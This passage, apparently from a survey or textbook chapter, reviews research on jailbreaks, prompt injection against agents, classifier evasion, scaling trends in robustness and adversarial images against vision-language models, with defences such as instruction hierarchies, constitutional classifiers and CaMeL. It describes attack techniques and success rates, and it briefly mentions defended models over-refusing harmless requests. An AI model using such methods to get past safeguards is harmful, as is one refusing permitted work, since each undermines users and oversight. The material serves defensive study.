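The encoded requests illustrate the second cause. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them, so its low figure is not due to safety training. GPT-4 could read them and sometimes complied. The evidence on competing objectives supports the argument less, because role-play attacks exploit that conflict and were less successful on GPT-4. Models with this conflict built into their training can evidently differ in how often they resolve it badly. The two models also differ in their safety training, so the table can't isolate the effect of size.

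More recent evidence comes from a public competition on indirect prompt injection, which the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and British and American government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 models' resistance with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. More capable models were slightly harder to attack ($r = -0.31$), but with so few models this could easily be chance ($p = 0.3$). Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2, though both models scored around 85% on the test. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

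These results concern injections and measure ability rather than size. They support the modest claim that scale alone is not enough, but not that scale is useless. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models resisted injections better.

### Training models to rank instructions

One way to change the training is to teach a model which instructions take priority. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ranked the system message first, then the user's messages, then text from tools such as web searches. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. The model learned to follow a lower-ranking instruction if it was compatible with the higher ones, and otherwise to answer as if that instruction were absent, or to refuse if that was impossible.

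This improved resistance by 63% against attacks that try to extract the system message. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by over 30%, although the training data contained none. However, the model also refused more harmless requests on two tests, both of which used requests designed to look suspicious.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state OpenAI's later version of the rule formally. Let $B_{i-1}$ be the set of responses that the higher-ranking parties allow, and $C_i$ the set that satisfies party $i$. Then

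$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if the two sets overlap} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the developer requires a certain file format, the user asks for Spanish, and a web page contains an instruction to write plain prose. The model should answer in Spanish in the required format and ignore the page's instruction. However, a model that rejects lower-priority instructions only when they conflict with higher-priority ones can still be attacked. A user who asks for a summary of an email hasn't forbidden the model to forward it, so an injected request to forward it doesn't conflict with the user's request. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by training their model to ignore all instructions in web pages, including any the user would have wanted it to follow.

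Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini in a way that resembles adversarial training for images. A separate attacking model wrote an instruction that conflicted with a higher-ranking one, tested it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it several times. GPT-5-Mini then trained on the result, and a short program checked whether it had obeyed the higher-ranking instruction. To discourage needless refusals, the researchers included tasks that only looked forbidden and counted refusing them as failure.

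They then paid 127 people to attack the model and refine their attempts. Each task was to break one type of rule on one system:

| System | Tasks with a successful attack | Success per attempt | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 1.5% | 33 |
| After training | 11.7% | 0.4% | 52 |
| After training, with an output monitor | 7.1% | 0.2% | 43 |

The output monitor is a second copy of the model that checks each answer. GPT-5-Mini's architecture and size did not change, so training must account for the drop from 36.2% to 11.7%. This is better evidence that training matters than any comparison between different models, although OpenAI was testing its own product on the kinds of task it had trained the model to handle.

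The training made GPT-5-Mini slightly worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. Its science and mathematics scores hardly changed, and its score on a separate test of needless refusals went from 0.91 to 0.90. The tasks that penalised refusals were needed, because without them a measure of helpfulness on sensitive requests fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

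On a fixed set of injection attacks, the trained model's score rose from 44% to 100%. However, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns against relying on fixed sets of known attacks, the same mistake that Athalye and colleagues had found in tests of image defences.

An outside test also found tool text to be the weaker point. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, reports that models obeyed the higher-ranking instruction 84.6% of the time when the system message and the user's message conflicted, and 69.6% of the time when the user's message and a tool's text conflicted. Models that did well on the first test didn't always do well on the second. Several models resisted unauthorised actions more reliably than injections that changed the language or facts of an answer.

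### Classifiers around the model

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and check its inputs and outputs. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and restricted topics, had language models generate examples of each, and trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's prompt. The other estimates, after each token of the model's answer, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if that likelihood gets too high.

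Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of a model guarded by classifiers, with rewards of up to $15,000. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on nearly all questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

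Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found ways around this design. Some attacks scattered a harmful request among harmless text, and some disguised the answer, sometimes so that it made sense only alongside the question. Such methods tend to make the model less capable. Two attacks combined a scattered request with a disguised answer that could be understood without the question. They cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the question and answer together. Testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. The older rate would give about four in 226,000, so the improvement could be due to chance.

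The new classifier also needed about 50% more computation than the old pair. Anthropic reduced this by having a cheap classifier check everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is a list of numbers that the guarded model has already computed while processing token $t$, and $W$ and $b$ are learned, so the probe adds almost no computation. The whole system needed less than a fortieth of the computation of the single classifier that reads question and answer together. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. After 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody had found a method that got all eight test questions answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. However, experts working outside the reward programme had broken an intermediate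 version with considerable effort and automated tools.

Wei and colleagues argued that a filter needs to be about as sophisticated as the model it guards. Anthropic's results suggest this requirement is too strict, since classifiers built from its small Haiku models protected the larger Opus 4 fairly well. A probe partly avoids the problem because it uses the large model's own processing of the text. All these figures are Anthropic's own and cover a narrow field. There is no reason to expect a classifier trained on weapons questions to stop an assistant from forwarding someone's email.

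### Limits on what an agent may do

Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are models that can act through tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reported success rates near 100% across many models in an earlier public competition. Dziemian and colleagues found far lower rates, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success rates depend heavily on the method of counting. GPT-5-Mini's rate was 36.2% per task but 1.5% per attempt. Dziemian and colleagues counted per attempt, and their 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts. An attack generally counted as a success only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it.

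The models look more vulnerable when results are counted by scenario rather than by attempt. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scored scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. If attempts were independent, a 0.5% success rate would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 tries. One attack template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with small changes. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on other models 44 to 81% of the time.

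Attackers in the competition could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so real attacks should succeed less often. However, the competition gave attackers only one turn. The organisers included employees of companies whose models they tested, and the models date from 2025. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, 16% worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

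They conclude that developers also need to restrict what an agent can do after reading untrusted text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how CaMeL does this with two language models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The second reads emails and web pages but can't use any tools. An ordinary program carries out the plan, keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before every action.

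With CaMeL, if a user asks an agent to send a file to a colleague whose address is in an email, an injection in that email can't add a step to the plan. It could still supply a false address, but the program records that the address came from untrusted text and can block the message. CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, while completing about as many tasks as an agent without it. Ordinary isolation is coarser. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an isolated agent with permission to send email can still send private data in a plausible message.

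CaMeL's protection depends on its rules and on the program that enforces them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and that some of its features make it hard to prove where data can flow. The design also suits some tasks better than others. It is easy to plan a summary before reading an email, but if a user tells an agent to "do whatever this email asks", the email's writer controls the plan.

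## Whether larger language models are harder to attack

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of size. A better test applies the same attacks to models of many sizes that one developer built in the same way. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) describe *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* as the first large public study of this kind.

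### Two model families and seven tasks

Howe and colleagues mainly studied Pythia, a family of ten language models with a consistent design, all trained on the same public collection of about 300 billion tokens. They replaced each model's output layer with a small classifier, which left models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They also used Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. These are closer to commercial systems, but the comparison is less controlled because the 18 trillion tokens of training data haven't been released and the models went through several further training stages.

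For each of six classification tasks, the team fine-tuned the models on 20,000 examples:

- Spam: is this email spam?
- IMDB: is this film review positive?
- Helpful and Harmless: two tasks built from people's preferences between chatbot answers
- PasswordMatch: are these two strings the same?
- WordLength: is the first word longer than the second?

The seventh task, StrongREJECT, measures whether the chat versions of Qwen2.5 refuse harmful requests. Another language model judges the answers, which is less reliable than checking a label.

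Very small models can also be tested on classification. Even the smallest Pythia model labelled 98% of unaltered emails correctly, but only the Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters or more refused over 90% of StrongREJECT's requests before any attack. The attack success rate again excludes examples that the model got wrong before the attack.

Each of the three attacks adds a short string of tokens to the input. One picks the tokens at random, one chooses them using the model's gradients, and one searches for them using only the model's outputs.

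### Size without safety training

On IMDB, larger Pythia models were much harder to attack. The gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no apparent difference.

The Qwen2.5 results were just as mixed. Larger models seemed somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam, and the trend on Helpful was unclear. Howe and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't guarantee robustness. The result depends heavily on the task, since a study limited to IMDB would have found a strong benefit from size.

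The exception was StrongREJECT, where every increase in size made the models harder to attack. The chat models had gone through safety training and the classifiers hadn't, which Howe and colleagues think explains the difference.

The attacker's side was more regular. Success rose smoothly with the computation spent on the attack, across models, sizes and methods. Comparing that computation between models takes some care, though. At $2N$ operations per token, the same attack costs a hundred times as much on a model a hundred times as large, even if the larger model is no more resistant. Howe and colleagues therefore divided the attack's computation by the computation used to pre-train the model. If the attacker runs $T$ tokens through the model, and the developer trained it on $D$ tokens, this gives

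$$\frac{2NT}{6ND} = \frac{T}{3D}$$

When an attack's computation is measured as a fraction of the model's pre-training computation, the parameter count cancels out, because both are roughly proportional to it. All Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, so a millionth of the pre-training computation is enough for forward passes on about 900,000 tokens at any model size. Attacks that use gradients also need backward passes, which add a constant factor. By this measure, larger models were still somewhat harder to attack in most, but not all, combinations of model family, task and attack.

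### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues next trained the classifiers against the attacks. In each round, they attacked the current model to produce 200 new adversarial examples, added these to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to below 20%. More rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size.

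Adversarial training usually maintained or improved accuracy on unaltered text, whereas Mądry and colleagues' image classifier had lost almost eight points. The training also took little computation, equal to 0.001% of that used in pre-training for Pythia models on Spam. An attack that used a millionth of the pre-training computation succeeded half the time before this training and less than 10% of the time afterwards.

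Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total, because each example takes more computation to process in a larger model. If a model ten times as large needs a third as many examples, its training still takes more than three times as much computation. Large models that started with an advantage in robustness kept it through adversarial training, but it didn't grow.

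Larger models did generalise better from the attacks they had trained on, but only to modest changes. The team trained models against attacks that added text at the end of the input, then moved the added text to a point 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the team put the text at the very beginning, no model of any size resisted reliably.

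The results also depended on which attack the team used for training. Training against the gradient attack protected models of all sizes from the weaker search attack. Training against random tokens gave small models some protection from the gradient attack, lowering its success rate from over 95% to under 75%, but did less for large ones. Howe and colleagues suspect that large models already had the simple protection this training can provide.

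### When attacker and defender both spend more

A developer can spend more on adversarial training, and an attacker can spend more on the attack. To compare the two, Howe and colleagues plotted the attack computation $A$ needed for a 2% success rate against the computation $D$ spent on adversarial training. They did this for Pythia models on Spam, with both axes logarithmic. A straight line on such a plot means that

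$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

where $s$ is the slope and $c$ sets the height of the line. When the defender doubles $D$, the attacker needs $2^s$ times as much computation to keep the same success rate. With a slope of 1, the attacker would also have to double. Every slope they measured was below 1, so if both sides double their computation, attacks succeed more often.

Small differences in the slope become large after repeated doublings. If the slope were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, then after ten doublings the defender would be spending 1,024 times as much as before, while the attacker would need to spend only 32 times as much to keep up.

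That comparison holds for a model of fixed size. For larger models, the lines on the plot are higher and further to the left, so the attacker needs more compute to overcome the same amount of adversarial training. In the formula, $c$ grows with model size. With a slope of 0.5, each time both sides double their compute, the attacker gains an advantage of $2/2^{0.5} \approx 1.41$ times. If the developer also moved to a larger model each time, and this raised $c$ by 41%, the two sides would stay even. A larger increase in $c$ would favour the defender. Howe and colleagues therefore suggest that large enough models, if adversarially trained, could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

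This is a long extrapolation, since the largest Pythia model has about a fifteenth as many parameters as GPT-3. The plot covers one simple task and one success threshold, and its horizontal axis counts only adversarial training, leaving out the compute needed to pre-train and run a larger model. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training, as real attacks often will.

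On the other hand, Howe and colleagues point out that methods which alter a model's internal values, instead of searching for adversarial text, need less computation than the defence they used and might improve the slope. Their measurements firmly support an advantage for the attacker at each size they tested. Defenders might gain the advantage later, but this would need to be checked on much larger models.

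### Safety training can outweigh size

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic asked people to provoke harmful answers from language models of different sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. This is called red-teaming, after the "red team" that plays the enemy in a military exercise. Among models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the larger ones were harder to attack. Models without this training, including one that was only prompted to behave well, showed no clear trend with size.

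The study used only three model sizes, and Howe and colleagues describe the overall link it found between size and robustness as weak. Still, the pattern fits their own results, in which the chat models with safety training became steadily more robust with size and the classifiers without it didn't.

One can also hold the size fixed and change the training. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, attacked four versions of Tulu 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, saved at successive stages of its training. One of their attacks put harmful requests into ready-made prompt templates and allowed ten attempts per request. It succeeded with these shares of the requests:

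| Training stage | Success of template attack |
|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 50% |
| Training on preferences between answers | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 90% |

Fine-tuning on example answers halved the attacks' success rate, but the two later stages undid most of the gain. The final stage rewarded correct results on tasks that a program can check, and Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this can make appropriate refusals a lower priority. The developers of Tulu 3 had also reported a decline in safety after the two later stages.

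Safety training also had uneven effects. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a version that had received extra reinforcement learning for safety. When another model kept rewriting the prompt, the extra training lowered the attack success rate from 98% to 75%. It barely changed the rate for template attacks (86% to 83%) and raised it for a gradient attack (36% to 67%). The safety training used natural-language prompts, which are very different from the strings a gradient attack produces.

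A comparison between a small and a large model can therefore show either one to be harder to attack if the developer trained them differently. This probably explains some of the conflicting results on size, because companies seldom publish enough about their safety training for anyone to correct for it.

### The attacker's costs

Studies also disagree because they limit the attacker in different ways. Most allow a fixed number of attempts, although one attempt with a gradient attack can require far more computation than one with a template. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead counted all the operations an attack needed to succeed on half of the requests, including those of any helper model. The table gives this count for three Qwen2.5 chat models in teraFLOPs (trillions of operations), with the success rate after ten attempts in brackets.

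| Parameters | Gradient attack | Rewriting by another model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| 3 billion | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |

The gradient attack needed 20 times as many resources against the largest model as against the smallest, while the template attack needed only 2.8 times as many. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against resource-intensive attacks but poorly against those that need few resources.

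The first half of this conclusion needs some qualification. Each step of the gradient attack takes nearly 15 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest, simply because the largest has about 15 times as many parameters. Greater resistance can account for only the small remainder of the 20-fold increase. Howe and colleagues removed this effect of model size when they divided by pre-training computation. An attacker does need more computation to attack a larger model, but the developer also needs more to answer every ordinary query.

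The template figure, by contrast, understates the increase, because the count includes the model that judges each answer, and that model adds the same amount whatever the size of the target. The success rates don't depend on this count, and they support the second half of the conclusion, since templates still worked on 94% of the requests with the 7-billion-parameter model.

Attackers can also save money by computing attacks on a small model and using them on a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this with the half-billion-parameter model and a newer one with 8 billion parameters. The attacks worked for 15% of the requests. (The paper names one source model in its description of the experiment and another in its results.) Further computation on the small model soon stopped helping, so this method doesn't replace attacking the large model directly.

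All of these models are small by current standards, and ten attempts is a low limit. The study also did not test attacks designed for a particular defence.

### The gap between attacker and target

Persuasion depends on the attacker's intelligence, unlike gradient attacks and templates. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack each other with methods modelled on human red-teaming, such as role-play and emotional appeals. They first fine-tuned 22 open models to stop them refusing to take part. The 29 targets also included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested over 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each.

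They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. More capable targets were harder to attack. Success fell gradually as the targets' scores approached the strongest attacker's score of about 62%, then quickly above that level.

To describe this, Panfilov and colleagues converted every percentage with the logit function, $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at 50% and stretches out the differences near 0 and 100%. The capability gap is the attacker's converted score $a$ minus the target's converted score $t$:

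$$\delta = \text{logit}(a) - \text{logit}(t), \qquad \text{logit}(\text{success rate}) = k\,\delta + b$$

They fitted $k$ and $b$ separately for each target. The median values, leaving out the early Llama models that fitted poorly, were $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$. When the attacker and target have equal ability, the gap is 0 and the formula predicts a success rate of about 31%.

Panfilov and colleagues used this formula to forecast the success of human red-teamers, whom they assumed to score 89.8%. Their constants give the following predictions:

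| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success for a human attacker |
|---|---|
| 62% | 89% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

The forecast assumes a fixed attacker, but people learn from earlier successes, share them, and can use capable models to help. The predictions are also very sensitive at the top of the scale, where a few faulty exam questions could change a target's score as much as a real difference in ability would. The general pattern is better supported than these numbers. A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 targets predicted the results for the closed models fairly well, although every closed model in that test was more capable than every attacker.

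The formula also helps explain why a larger model can look safer in one study and be no safer in practice. If the attacker stays the same, it is less likely to succeed against a more capable target. If attacker and target improve by the same amount, the gap between them doesn't change, and neither does the predicted success rate. Older models that stay in use become easier to attack each time someone releases a stronger open model. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers retest deployed systems after each such release.

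Four early Llama models from Meta didn't fit the curve. They resisted attacks from much more capable models, probably because of their safety training. The Llama 2 models were known for refusing even some harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B appears to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

Scores in the social-science parts of the exam predicted an attacker's success better than scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion and psychological insight might matter, but the evidence is only a correlation, and a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure persuasion.

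Prompt injection may not follow the same pattern, since Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between general ability and resistance to it.

### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones, which researchers call inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) collected eleven tasks that show this through a public contest. In one, the model had to repeat a sentence without obeying an instruction inside it, which is a simple form of prompt injection. The paper suggests that the causes include models' tendency to repeat memorised text instead of following the prompt, and to imitate undesirable patterns in the training data. On some tasks the trend reversed at larger sizes, as it had on TruthfulQA.

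A larger model can also use more of its prompt, including any text written by an attacker. Howe and colleagues cite evidence that attacks that fill a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour often work better on larger models with longer inputs. They note that nobody has yet separated the effect of more examples from that of longer input.

More recently, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked three sizes of one family of reward models, none of which had adversarial training as far as they knew. If a reward model gives high scores to bad answers, the language model trained on those scores will learn to produce them. In the first three rows of the table, an attack succeeds if an edited bad answer scores higher than a good one. In the last row, it succeeds if an unrelated sentence raises the score of a good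 answer.

| Attack | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple character and word edits | 86.0% | 57.3% | 84.0% |
| Word swaps guided by gradients | 86.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |
| Word swaps that fit the context | 95.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% |
| Inserted sentence | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The middle-sized model, with 3 billion parameters, resisted edits best. The largest was the most vulnerable to inserted sentences, although these rarely worked on any of the models. Three sizes are too few to tell whether the middle-sized model did best because of its size, but the results contradict the idea that a larger and more accurate scoring model must be more robust.

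Tamber and colleagues also show how much such comparisons depend on the attacker's effort. They tested a search model, which finds passages relevant to a query, before and after adversarial training. With a limited number of edits, attacks succeeded 72% of the time before training and 9% after it. With a longer and wider search, they succeeded almost 100% of the time before training and 78% after it. The limited test therefore made the training look much more effective than it was against a stronger attack. A comparison of model sizes could mislead in the same way if larger models only take longer to break.

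### A theory of robustness to misleading examples

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, try to prove that larger models are more robust. They study learning from examples in the prompt, and ask how much worse a model's predictions can get if an adversary shifts the kinds of task it meets. For a shift of size $\rho$, they derive the bound

$$\text{worst-case error} \le \text{ordinary error} + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{n}} + \text{small terms}$$

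Here $d$ is the number of input features, $n$ is the number of examples in the prompt, $m$ is the length of the vectors in each attention head, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ don't depend on $\rho$, $m$ or $n$. Suppose one accepts an increase in error of $\varepsilon$ and has enough examples to ignore the last main term. The model can then tolerate a shift of at least

$$\rho = \frac{\varepsilon}{C_1}\sqrt{\frac{m}{d}}$$

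so heads four times as large would double the guaranteed tolerance.

The proof covers a much simpler network than any language model in use. It has a single layer of linear attention, without softmax or feed-forward networks, and solves linear regression problems. The measure of size also corresponds poorly to parameter count. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has heads of 64 numbers, while the 1.5-, 3- and 7-billion-parameter models all have heads of 128, as does GPT-3. Developers have mostly enlarged their models by adding heads and layers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that layers add to the effective capacity, but they haven't proved it, and in their tests the gain faded in deeper models.

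They also tested 21 real language models with up to 7 billion parameters by mislabeling some of the examples in the prompt. They measured the largest share of wrong labels at which a model still classified at least 70% of new cases correctly. Within the Qwen2.5 chat models, with eight examples in the prompt, this share rose from 0.44 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.59 at 3 billion. With four examples, it was slightly higher for the 3-billion-parameter model (0.60) than for the 7-billion-parameter one (0.57). Models that couldn't do the task from correct examples tolerated almost no wrong labels at any size.

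These figures are hard to interpret. Some exceed 0.5, which is supposed to be the largest share of wrong labels in the experiment. If most of the labels in a prompt are wrong, a model that learned the task from them should give wrong answers, so a model that still answers correctly is probably relying on its pre-training. That could be a useful kind of robustness, but the theory doesn't describe it. Zhang and colleagues call this evidence qualitative and didn't test jailbreaks, so the paper's title claims more than its results support.

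### More computation for each answer

A developer can also give a model more computation without making it larger, by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, tested this on the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. Attacks generally became less successful as the models used more computation, and in many tests the success rate approached zero, even though OpenAI had done no adversarial training for these tasks. There were exceptions, and the researchers also found new attacks that target the reasoning itself.

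One plausible explanation is that a model with more time can compare a suspicious request with its rules before it replies. This would help only if the rules are clear and the model applies them. The explanation also fits Panfilov and colleagues' account of their own results, that capable models are better at following safety guidelines and working out what a user intends.

Developers pay for adversarial training once, but they pay for longer reasoning on every query, including harmless ones. Attackers can spend more too. Panfilov and colleagues cite studies in which attack success kept rising with the number of attempts and the computation spent on generating attacks. Nobody in these studies has made a plot for inference like the one Howe and colleagues made for adversarial training, so it isn't known which side gains when both spend more.

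## Attacks on language models through images

Many language models now accept images as well as text, and an attacker whose text prompts fail may have more success with an image. These models process images through an image encoder, so methods that researchers developed to attack image classifiers also work against them.

Some attackers want the model to describe an image wrongly, for instance to spread a false story. Others use an image instead of text to deliver a jailbreak or a prompt injection. A defence against one of these attacks may do little against the others.

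### How a picture reaches the language model

Most open vision-language models join an image encoder $\phi$, often taken from CLIP, to a language model (LM) through a small adapter, also called a projection. In the simplest case, the projection is a single table of weights $W$. For a picture $x$, the language model then receives the converted vectors $W\phi(x)$ along with the embeddings $e$ of the user's tokens:

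$$\text{reply} = \text{LM}\big(W\phi(x),\ e(t_1),\dots,e(t_n)\big)$$

LLaVA, a widely studied open model, joins CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder in this way to Vicuna, a chat model with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

An attacker who has the weights can compute how each pixel affects the loss $L$ on a chosen reply. Writing $v$ for the projected vectors $W\phi(x)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial v}\; W\; \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial x}$$

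An attacker can change a pixel value by 1/255 and still have a valid image, and similar images usually give similar losses, so the gradient is a good guide at every step. With words, the gradient can only suggest replacements for the attacker to try. Images have this advantage even though there are far more of them to search. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 150,528 numbers in a small photograph can take up to 17 values, which allows about $10^{185{,}000}$ pictures, while ten positions in a text allow only about $10^{45}$ combinations of the 32,000 tokens in Vicuna's vocabulary.

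The vectors projected from an image don't have to match any token in the vocabulary, so a picture can give the language model inputs that no typed text could. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) calls this continuous input a weak link and adds that the encoder, which developers usually keep frozen, has no defence of its own. Using a larger language model doesn't change the encoder. CLIP's ViT-L/14 has about 300 million parameters whether it is paired with the 7-billion-parameter or the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna.

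### Written labels that override the object

The simplest attack adds writing or symbols to an image and needs no gradients. It works on CLIP, which learned to recognise written words while being trained to match pictures with captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a unit in CLIP's image encoders that responded to photographs of spiders, the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another unit responded to piggy banks and dollar signs, and OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes how dollar signs could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Photographs of handwritten words often worked too, so an attacker needs only pen and paper.

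*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* measured the effect of printing a text at the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Without the text, a linear classifier on CLIP's outputs labelled 74.2% of the photographs correctly. An attack succeeded if the classifier ranked the intended wrong label first.

| Added text | Intended label | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
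| "trash" | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The best attacks reached a success rate of 97%. Adding the word "pizza" to one photograph of a chihuahua raised the probability of the label "pizza" to 83.7% and cut that of "Chihuahua" from 17.5% to 1.5%. The team had picked these texts because they worked well, so a random word would probably do worse. The encoder in these tests was a ResNet, so the weakness doesn't depend on the Transformer and more likely comes from training on captions.

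Text in an image can mislead CLIP partly because of how the classification task is set up. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* shows an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod", which CLIP classified as an iPod. The classifier had to choose between "apple" and "iPod", and neither label describes the picture well. Better wording of the options makes such errors much rarer, but it doesn't help against altered pixels. In *Pixels still beat text*, Fort put a sticker reading "BIRD" on a picture of a dog, which CLIP then labelled a bird. A small targeted change to the pixels switched the label from bird to frog.

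*Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) later searched for unrelated words and logos that mislead a model, and showed that the text doesn't have to name the wrong label. Such words and logos exist because web pictures contain so much branding. Some combinations succeeded every time, and the attacks were up to 90% effective on models that the search hadn't used.

*Dyslexify* defends CLIP against attacks that use written labels by finding the attention heads that pass on information about text and switching them off, without further training. This improved performance on labelled pictures by up to 22.06% and lowered standard accuracy by less than 1%. The method suits a system that checks photographs of skin for disease, one of the uses tested, but not an assistant that has to read receipts or street signs.

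### Pictures that override refusals

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2023) compared text and images as ways to make chat models produce abusive language. When the attacker controlled up to 30 tokens of text, the best search method then available succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, but up to 84% of the time against GPT-2, which had no safety training.

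Vicuna's low figure could mean that its training worked or that the attack was weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues made test cases on GPT-2 that they had already solved by brute force. The best search method solved only 11.1% of them, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failure against Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that Vicuna was safe.

Carlini and colleagues used images to attack LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4, with full access to the weights, and got the chosen abusive text from all of them in every test. They started from random noise and did not tightly limit how much the image could change, so this experiment doesn't show that an ordinary photograph can hide such an attack. They also counted an attack as successful if the abusive words appeared anywhere in the reply. When they asked one attacked model how to get away with murder,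 it complied, but its advice was poor.

Attacks on LLaVA needed the smallest image changes. Carlini and colleagues call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the other models, but they measured a difference of about three to four and a half times. They couldn't say which design choice was responsible.

They also predicted that better text attacks would eventually break chat models too, and the automated search that Zou and colleagues published the following month broke them. Attackers could therefore achieve the same result with text, but images made it easier.

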